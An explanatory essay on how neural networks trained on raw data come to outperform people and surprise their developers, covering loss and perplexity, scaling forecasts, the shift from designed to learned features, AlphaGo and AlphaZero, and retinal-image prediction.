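# How neural networks trained on raw data come to exceed human ability and surprise their developers

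## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the values. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights and get much of their ability from practice at predicting text. Neural networks now outperform people at a growing range of tasks, and some of the results have surprised their developers.

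In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes AI as "grown more than designed". A model is, roughly, the result of running a simple optimization step many times on an enormous amount of computing power. Pachocki writes that OpenAI tries to make testable predictions about its models, but its large training runs remain experiments, "and we are sometimes surprised by their results". There is also no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a model will behave on inputs unlike those it met in training. Pachocki's statement carries some weight because he sees results that outsiders do not. But he is arguing for caution in AI development and does not list the surprises, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

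The claim is that neural networks trained on raw data can exceed human ability and that their abilities go beyond what their developers predict. Neither part can be tested until "exceed" and "go beyond" are defined, and those definitions depend on how training works.

### Representations, features and raw data

A neural network first turns its input into numbers. For text, it cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The numbers then go through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The numbers at a given layer are the network's representation of the input. A feature is one property that the representation encodes, such as an edge in a photograph or the sentiment of a sentence.

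For decades engineers wrote many of the features themselves. Someone building a spam filter, for example, might have had the program count exclamation marks. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) calls this work important but labour-intensive, and says it shows a weakness of the learning algorithms of the time, which could not extract the useful information from the data on their own. The paper surveys methods that let the training procedure find the features instead. In a deep network, which has many layers, later layers build on the features of earlier ones, and researchers hope the features become more abstract in later layers.

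These networks train on unstructured data, meaning text, images, sound or sequences without labels or hand-defined fields. Doctors' written notes are unstructured, unlike a hospital's table of ages and blood pressures. The word "unstructured" is a little misleading, because notes, photographs and novels are full of statistical patterns. Those patterns make self-supervised learning possible, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, the network predicts the next word of a sentence, and its prediction is then checked against the actual word.

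### One training step

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how language models are trained, starting from random weights. The network reads a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula turns the probability of the token that actually came next into a loss, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust the weights so that the true sequence becomes more likely.

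Take the text "She put the kettle on the", followed in the original by "stove". Suppose that only four tokens could come next and that the network gives each a probability of 0.25. (A real model chooses among tens of thousands.) The loss on this prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true token:

−ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. If the network had given "stove" a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero.

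The four probabilities come from four scores in the network's last layer. To get a token's probability, the network raises *e* to the power of that token's score and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all four. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to each score. For the true token the slope is its probability minus one, here −0.75, and for each wrong token it is that token's probability, here 0.25. A gradient step moves every score a little way against its slope. With a step size of 0.25, the score for "stove" goes up by about 0.19 and the other three go down by about 0.06 each. The probability of "stove" rises to 0.30, and the loss falls:

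−ln 0.30 = 1.20 nats

In a real network, the step changes the weights, which changes the scores. The same weights are used to predict other sentences, so an adjustment that helps with kettles and stoves also alters the network's predictions about pans, ovens and perhaps physics homework. Over billions of steps, adjustments that help across many texts reinforce one another, while those that help with only one sentence tend to cancel out. Features that lower the loss accumulate in this way without anyone specifying them.

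### Loss and perplexity

Cross-entropy loss is the average of these single-token losses over a text of *T* tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token number *t* after reading all the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the terms from the first token to the last. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^L

In the example, perplexity falls from 4 to 3.33. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits. They then calculate perplexity as 2^L, which gives the same value.

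Measured in bits, the loss is also the average number of bits per token that an ideal coding scheme would need to store the text, given the model's predictions. Greene explains that existing coding methods come within a couple of bits of that minimum over a long sequence. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, puts training a compressor on a very large body of data at the centre of modern AI, and says that most of developers' other techniques harness the intelligence that results.

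Comparing two models by their loss per token can be misleading if they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39 nats. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. Its average loss per token is 0.69 nats, half as much, although both models gave the whole word a probability of 0.25. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists differences in tokenizers and data among the main obstacles to comparing developers by perplexity.

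Mowshowitz also objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which a network learns by prediction from raw data. This produces a base model. Developers then use post-training to shape how the model behaves, through examples, human preferences or rewards. A large part of post-training today is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the actions that earn more reward become more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI developer Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Kaplan also says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

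Training after pretraining can add a great deal of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. They scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. No one could have predicted this difference from pretraining loss alone.

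### What "exceeds human ability" can mean

In its weakest sense, the claim means that a model beats people at the task it was trained on. Language models did this early. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in passages of web text, and revealed the right answer after every guess. Across 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, scored 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

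Tokens are an awkward unit for people, and when the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. Models are also trained to assign a probability to every possible token, not just to guess the most likely one, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. Because no one can write down 50,000 probabilities, participants saw two candidate tokens, the true one and one generated by a small model, and said how likely a given one was to be correct. The researchers used these judgments to estimate the loss. The estimate could be off by about half a bit, but the difference between people and models was much larger than that, and people again did worse than fairly small models.

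This result explains how a model that learns from human writing can exceed human skill, at least in this narrow sense. Training scores the network's predictions against the actual text rather than against human guesses about what comes next, so the quality of those guesses doesn't limit how well the network can predict. But the result is little evidence of how useful the models are. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people still regarded the language models of that time as worse than humans at answering questions and writing code.

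A second meaning is that a model does better than typical people at a task people care about, and a third is that it does better than the best expert. The gap between these two standards can be large. Suppose a sample of adults averages 60 on an exam, the leading specialist gets 90 and a model gets 75. The model is above typical human ability and well below the human best, and a headline could truthfully report either. For a system that has read the work of many experts, beating the best of them needs more explanation than beating the average person.

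The most demanding meaning is discovery, in which the model finds something that no one knew. An ordinary exam cannot show this, since whoever wrote it already knew the answers. The evidence has to be a result that others can check, such as a proof or a laboratory measurement, along with good reason to think the result was not already known.

None of these meanings requires a model to be better than people at everything. A model may make a discovery in one field and fail at a routine office task. Pachocki argues in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities.

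### What "outruns prediction" can mean

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described a paradox. Loss on a broad range of text falls so regularly as model size, data and computing power increase that developers can fit formulas to it, known as scaling laws, but specific abilities are harder to predict. They compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day.

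Both can be true because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million in the training text is the answer to an addition problem, and a model goes from hopeless to perfect on those tokens, cutting its loss on them by 5 nats. The overall loss falls by only 0.000005 nats, which is too little to see on a graph, even though the model has learned to add.

A developer can fail to foresee an ability in several ways. One is not knowing *whether* a model will have it, and the developer may still not know after training. Ganguli and colleagues note that an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to give the model an input that calls for it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject, so a product apparently made for one purpose gave access to the full range of the underlying model's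 abilities.

Developers can also fail to predict *when* an ability will appear. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Someone could have confidently expected language models to learn addition eventually without knowing at what size. Developers can also fail to predict *how strong* an ability will be. A family of Google models that write programs improved very little while growing a hundredfold. Then doubling the size once more, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, raised the share of generated programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%.

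The last question is *which ability comes next*. When OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. That may well be right, but the claim covers everyone and has no survey of forecasts to support it. It also doesn't distinguish between people who made no forecast and people whose forecasts failed. A specific forecast that failed is stronger evidence of surprise than the absence of a forecast.

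### The case that progress is more regular than it looks

Some researchers think the surprise comes largely from how abilities are measured. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even if the underlying skill improves steadily. The research blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) summarizes work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in which changing the metric can turn an abrupt jump into smooth, predictable improvement.

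Others have shown that ordinary benchmark scores can be forecast directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a short formula to twelve benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α

*Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. *C* is the computing power spent on training, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If *α* is 0.3 and accuracy starts at 37%, ten times the computing power raises it to 61%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 78%. Fitted on smaller training runs, the formula predicted the accuracy of larger ones to within about 2 percentage points on average, though the error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

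That is good evidence that developers can forecast how strong an ability will be once it has begun to show, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast when one will begin. The fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and the predictions extended to at most 6.7 times the computing power of those runs. GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on addition came with a more than thirteenfold increase in parameters. A formula for benchmark scores also cannot forecast an ability for which nobody has built a benchmark.

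Progress also looks steadier when many tests are combined into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the research group's combined index and finds that a single change of pace, a 90% acceleration in April 2024, describes the trend well. A forecast made in March 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have been too low. The trend in loss has also changed pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's published figures have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Scaling laws relate loss to the resources used in training, not to calendar time.

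If poor measurement caused most of the surprise, better tests should reduce it, but measurement is currently getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organization METR report this for the skills that matter to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Pachocki reports in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than others, which makes forecasts least reliable for abilities that are hard to score.

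## From designed features to learned features, 1986 to 2012

### When people designed the features

Until about 2012, most computer vision systems worked in two stages. A fixed program turned a photograph into a list of features that researchers had designed, and a simple classifier then learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature. Many successful features were counts of edges. SIFT, a widely used method, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the patch around each one by the directions in which brightness changes.

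Suppose the pixels to the left and right of a point have brightness 50 and 80, and the pixels below and above it have brightness 60 and 100. Brightness rises by 30 from left to right and by 40 from bottom to top, so the slope has size 50 and an angle of 53 degrees. SIFT sorts angles into eight bins of 45 degrees each, so this point adds 50 to the bin for 45 to 90 degrees. Leaving aside some smoothing, the program does this for every pixel in the patch and keeps separate totals for each cell of a four-by-four grid. That gives a vector of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which the program rescales to a standard length.

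These steps drew on a lot of knowledge about photographs. Brightening a whole scene by a fixed amount doesn't change the differences between pixels, and the rescaling cancels a change in contrast. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) described a method, known as HOG, that used grids of similar counts to find people in photographs. Its designers tested how each stage affected the results. Their version separated pedestrians from other images almost perfectly on an existing test set, so they built a harder one.

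Speech recognition had a similar division of labour. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how standard systems turned the sound wave into a short list of coefficients. Engineers had designed this step to discard information they considered irrelevant, and training did not change it. A statistical model then scored how well each slice of sound matched each part of a speech sound.

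With this approach, the classifier cannot recover information that the designers discarded. If the features leave out colour, the system cannot learn to use it, even from a million labelled photographs of ripe and unripe tomatoes. A new kind of problem could also require experts to rework the features.

### Backpropagation

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, pointed out that people also set the feature detectors by hand in the perceptron, an early type of neural network, so training could not change what the detectors represented. Their own procedure trained hidden units, which lie between a network's input and its output. Hidden units are difficult to train because the training data include the right answers for the output but not for the hidden units.

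Backpropagation solves the problem by working backwards from the error. Suppose an output unit produces *y* when the right answer is *d*, and the error is ½(*y* − *d*)². The unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function with slope *y*(1 − *y*). One of those inputs comes from a hidden unit with output *h*, through a weight *w*. Calculus then gives three slopes:

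δ = (y − d) × y(1 − y), the slope of the error with respect to the output unit's total input

δ × h, the slope with respect to the weight

δ × w, the slope with respect to the hidden unit's output

If *y* is 0.8, *d* is 1, *h* is 0.5 and *w* is 2, then δ is −0.032 and the slope for the hidden unit is −0.064. Because this slope is negative, the error would fall if the hidden unit were more active on this input. The procedure therefore adjusts the weights that feed the hidden unit to make it more active, and it repeats the calculation for any layers below. With several output units, it adds up their contributions to the slope. Over many examples, the hidden unit comes to respond to whatever in the input helps the network get its answers right.

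Rumelhart and colleagues tested this on the task of deciding whether a row of six on/off inputs is symmetrical, which no weighted sum of the inputs can do. For example, with two inputs, the symmetrical patterns are 00 and 11, and their scores add up to w₁ + w₂. The scores of 01 and 10 add up to the same amount, so no threshold can separate the symmetrical patterns from the other two.

After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, a network with two hidden units had learned to detect symmetry. The weights from one half of the row had sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, and the weights from the other half mirrored them with opposite signs, so symmetrical patterns cancelled to zero. Each of the eight possible half-rows gave a different total, so only its mirror image could cancel it.

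This shows the difference between changing features and reweighting fixed ones. A classifier built on designed features calculates

score = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

where *x* is the input and each φ is a feature. Training changes only the *w*'s. If the answer does not lie in any weighted sum of those features, more data will not help. In a network trained by backpropagation, the φ's contain weights too, and training changes them.

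A second test used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to name the other person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about age or nationality. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the remaining four right. One hidden unit had come to distinguish English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had labeled people by generation, but the network learned the distinction because it helped predict relatives.

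Others had independently developed methods similar to backpropagation, and Paul Werbos had described the idea in 1974. But backpropagation did not immediately replace designed features. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton write that networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that starting from random weights was hopeless. They say the real problem was a lack of labelled data and computing power.

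### Why distributed and layered features help

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2012 survey that learned representations can do more than save labour. Part of their argument is that a set of features can distinguish far more cases than the same number of prototypes. A program that describes an animal by reporting the nearest of ten stored prototypes can tell apart ten cases. If it instead records ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the animal has fur, wings or hooves, it can tell apart up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With twenty of each, the limits are 20 and more than a million.

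A representation like the list of features is distributed: several features together describe each input, and each feature helps to describe many inputs. This also makes better use of data. If 1,024 examples are spread evenly over the combinations, a system that treats every combination separately has only one example of each, while a system that learns about fur has 512 examples of animals with it and 512 without. This helps only if what the system learns about fur in one animal mostly holds for others.

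*Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, gives an example from language. If a network represents Tuesday and Thursday by similar lists of numbers, those lists have similar effects on the rest of the network, so much of what it learns about one day automatically applies to the other.

Layers allow another kind of reuse, because many higher-layer features can draw on the same lower-layer feature. This matters most when the data consist of parts within parts, as a face contains eyes and an eye contains edges. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied such data with the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial tasks inspired by the structure of language and images.

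A small task in the same spirit is to assign one of four labels to a row of eight symbols, each of them A, B, C or D. One table replaces each pair of neighbouring symbols with one of four larger parts, so that eight symbols become four parts. A second table combines those four parts into two, and a third turns the remaining pair into a label. Each table has 16 entries, one for each possible pair, which makes 48 altogether. A system that memorized the label of every possible row would need 4⁸ = 65,536 entries.

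If each table uses its four outcomes equally often, four different pairs stand for the same part, and swapping one for another never changes the label. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn their tasks by forming representations that stay the same under such swaps, which gives a precise meaning to the hope that later layers become more abstract.

Training may not find a compact solution even when one exists. Petrini's thesis, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* (2023), cites earlier work on this problem. The amount of data such tasks require in principle grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but standard training methods cannot in practice find the solution from so little. Correlations between the input and the answer are critical. If a particular pair of symbols makes one label slightly more likely,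 training can use that correlation to begin adjusting the weights. But when no part of the input helps predict the label without all the others, training has little to guide its small adjustments.

### Pretraining and the cat detector

In 2006 Hinton and others found a way to make deep networks easier to train. They trained each layer in turn, without labels, to capture the structure of its input, and used its output as the data for the next layer. They then trained the whole network on labelled examples. In 2012 many researchers regarded this unsupervised pretraining as the way to make deep networks work. Hinton, Deng and colleagues wrote that pretraining gave training a better starting point and reduced overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training data.

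Speech recognition provided some of the early evidence that deep networks worked. A Microsoft system reported in Bengio and colleagues' survey cut the word error rate on one benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5%, using the same 309 hours of training speech as the older method. But learned features had not replaced all the designed ones. The networks that Hinton and colleagues describe still received coefficients designed by engineers, and an older recognizer supplied the targets for the final stage of training.

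*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a much larger experiment on images at Google. The researchers took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on them, without labels, for three days on 1,000 machines. The network had to encode each frame and then reconstruct the frame from that encoding. A penalty encouraged it to use few features at a time and to group similar ones.

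The researchers then looked for units that responded to particular things. For cats, they used 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other images, so a program that always answered "no cat" would be right 64.8% of the time. The best unit in the trained network was right about 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the best unit in the same network before training, when its weights were random. For human faces, the best trained unit was right 81.7% of the time, and the baseline was again 64.8%.

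The cat detector was less impressive than its name suggests. It made a little over a quarter fewer errors than answering "no cat" for every image would have. The network learned the feature from unlabelled video, but nothing in its training linked that feature to the word "cat", so Le and colleagues needed labelled test images to find the right unit and choose its threshold.

They also tested whether the learned features were useful on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had labelled. On a version with about 22,000 categories, the network reached 15.8% accuracy, while the best previous system had reached 9.3%. The same network without unsupervised pretraining reached 13.6%, so pretraining accounted for only about a third of the improvement. Pretraining mattered more on an older version with about 10,000 categories, where the network scored 19.2% with it and 16.1% without it,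 which was below the previous record of 16.7%.

### AlexNet

ImageNet, released in 2009, received little attention in its first couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Its annual contest used 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. One standard measure counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses.

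The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in 2012, now called AlexNet, had 60 million weights in eight layers. It took in raw pixel values, adjusted only by subtracting an average, and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. A simpler function in each unit, max(0, *x*), made training several times faster. To reduce overfitting, the researchers switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each step, and they cropped and mirrored the photographs to make 2,048 versions of each.

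AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which used designed features. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would also have won.

Training turned the first layer's 96 filters into detectors for edges at various angles and for patches of colour. These detectors were close to the starting point of SIFT and HOG, and the later layers built on them. Removing any of the middle layers raised the error on the network's single best guess by about 2 percentage points.

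AlexNet is evidence that networks can learn features, but not that they can learn from raw data alone, because people had labelled every training image. Krizhevsky and colleagues left out unsupervised pretraining to keep their experiments simple, though they wrote that they expected it to help.

The result changed vision researchers' minds about neural networks. In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had rejected a neural-network paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field had assumed that a network could never learn to classify objects in natural images from labelled examples alone. After the contest, sceptics asked whether the method would work on other visual tasks and whether other groups could reproduce it. Within a year or two it had worked on other tasks and other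 groups had reproduced it, and the field switched to deep networks. By 2015 error rates had fallen by another factor of three.

Researchers also revised their 2012 view that deep networks needed unsupervised pretraining to get started. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that pretraining was historically important for making deep networks trainable, but that newer kinds of units and connections made it much less relevant for that purpose. The researchers of 2012 were right, though, that unlabelled data would be valuable. Pretraining also improves performance on new examples, and this benefit turned out to be very important because it lets developers train very large models on unlabelled text.

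### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton draws a general rule from this history. He argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps in the short term but eventually holds them back. As computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more computing power, above all search and learning, overtake these systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers discarded methods such as SIFT. He wants people to build in only the methods a system needs to discover things for itself.

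The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen agrees with part of this but thinks the history is more complicated. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is one of Sutton's main examples. Nielsen points out that although it examined some 200 million positions per second, it judged them using about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn that might soon capture something, and this mattered in the second game of the match. DeepMind's later AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that on 1997 hardware the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

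Nielsen objects more generally to the word "ultimately", because it could mean in five years or in a hundred, and someone choosing a method today needs to know which. He also quotes researchers who found that some physics problems were close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning until they built the known symmetries into the network. He says that better algorithms from human understanding have advanced the factoring of whole numbers far more than faster computers have.

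Sutton concedes that human knowledge helps in the short term, so much of the disagreement is about timing. His lesson describes speech and vision well, but it is weaker as a universal law because he chose the examples, and computation won in all of them. Exact knowledge, such as a symmetry in physics, also differs from a rule of thumb about rooks in chess. A network that has to learn an exact symmetry from examples uses data to learn something its designers could have built in.

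### What people still design

Neural networks learn their individual features, but people still design the structure of the network. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Its first layer had about 35,000 filter weights. With separate weights at every position, that layer would have needed about 105 million, more than the entire network contained. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that such networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images".

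The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, assumes less about its input. Each position in a layer calculates how relevant the others are and takes a weighted average of their representations. Training determines what counts as relevant, but people chose this way of moving information between positions. They also choose how the tokenizer splits text. If it splits 12345 into 123 and 45, the network has to learn arithmetic from those pieces.

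Training data can determine which features form at all. Le and colleagues tested this by removing every video frame in which a standard program detected a face and retraining the network. The best face unit's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, no better than simple filters taken directly from the training images. Removing one of the network's designed components, which evened out local contrast, lowered accuracy only to 78.5%.

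These choices still matter in 2026. Developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare, partly because their tokenizers and data differ. Lorica attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, in which developers choose the problems and decide what earns a reward. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so the lead does not reflect human design alone.

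## Beyond human skill in games, medical images and proteins, 2016 to 2022

AlexNet learned from labels that people had written, so its training rewarded agreement with people. Between 2016 and 2022, other networks exceeded human skill because they learned from sources of correct answers other than human labels. Some learned from the results of games, where the rules determine the winner. Others learned to find information in medical images and protein sequences that people did not know how to read there, with correct answers taken from patients' records or the sequences themselves.

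### AlphaGo and its human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *AlphaGo*, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, puts the number of possible board positions at 10¹⁷⁰ and notes that decades of work had produced only amateur-level programs. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. Both guided a tree search, which looks ahead along promising lines of play.

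*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from 30 million positions in games between human experts, and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. According to Google, the score surprised AlphaGo's developers too.

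Training only to predict experts' moves could not easily have produced this result. A model trained to imitate people can sometimes beat them, as a later chess model trained on weak players' games did, but Lee was among the best players alive. Self-play rewards moves that lead to a win, even if no expert would have chosen them. It was still unclear how much AlphaGo's strength depended on the human games it had learned from, so in 2017 DeepMind trained a version without them.

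### How AlphaGo Zero improves on itself

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of Go. Its input is a stack of 17 grids. Eight show where Black's stones have been over the last eight moves, eight show White's, and one shows whose turn it is. A single network turns this into a probability *p* for each legal move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

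Suppose there are only three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program does not simply play A. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to the running average for every move on the way there. At each turn the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

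Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here *Q* is the average value found so far for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

Suppose that after 100 simulations the search has tried A 90 times, with an average of 0.1, B 9 times, with an average of 0, and C once, with a result of −0.5. With *c* set to 1, the totals are 0.17 for A, 0.30 for B and 0 for C, so the next simulation tries B. If the positions that follow look good, B's average rises and the search returns to it more often. After 1,600 simulations the counts might be 400, 1,120 and 80, or 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 as fractions. B now has the largest share, although the network on its own rated A highest.

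The program picks its move using these fractions, which the formulas call π, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then supply the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty on large weights. If the network had estimated *v* at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is 1.09. It is the same cross-entropy that language models use, except that the target is the search's distribution over moves instead of the token that came next. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's fractions exactly.

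Without searching, the trained network can propose moves close to those that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better proposals and usually improves on them again. Game results correct the network's errors, and the process uses no human judgments about good play. If the network overrates some kind of position, games that reach such positions end in losses, and training lowers its estimates.

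Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's specialized chips, while the version that defeated Lee used 48.

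AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo, so the match does not isolate the effect of dropping human games. DeepMind made a closer comparison by training a network on expert games and testing it against the self-taught one. The network trained on expert games was always better at predicting experts' moves, but after about 15 hours of training, the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win. The self-taught network's failure to match experts is informative only because the program also won, since a beginner fails to match them too. *Neural Networks for Chess* therefore goes too far when it suggests that this failure may be even stronger proof of superhuman play than the games against Lee.

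### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero also allowed for draws and stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board, which chess and shogi lack. It played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

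| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish was then a program of the older type, which scored a position as a weighted sum of features such as pawn structure and king safety. It examined 70 million positions per second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000, but AlphaZero's learned judgment made up for the difference.

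AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 chips to generate games during that time. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. During training, AlphaZero also independently found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings, so self-play rediscovered some human knowledge as well as going beyond it.

The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. People also supplied the rules and a way of representing the board. Above all, the method needs a result that a computer can check millions of times with little computation. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers, but in other fields, such as medicine, the result of a decision may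 take years to appear.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A network can surpass people without playing against itself if its data contain information that people have overlooked. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) tested this at Google on photographs of the back of the eye. They trained networks on images from 284,335 patients, using facts from the patients' records as the right answers. About 48,000 of the patients came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and the rest from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The researchers tested the networks on other patients from both sources.

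The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97 in both test groups. This means that for a randomly chosen man and woman, there is about a 97% chance that the network gives the man the higher score for "male". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Other predictions varied in quality. In the UK Biobank group, the network's age estimates were off by an average of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age. For smoking the AUC was only 0.71, and for body mass index the network barely beat guessing the average. Poplin and colleagues wrote that experts had not thought these factors were present or measurable in retinal images. They did not compare the network with doctors, so the human score is an assumption, though a reasonable one for sex, since eye doctors had no known sign to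 look for.

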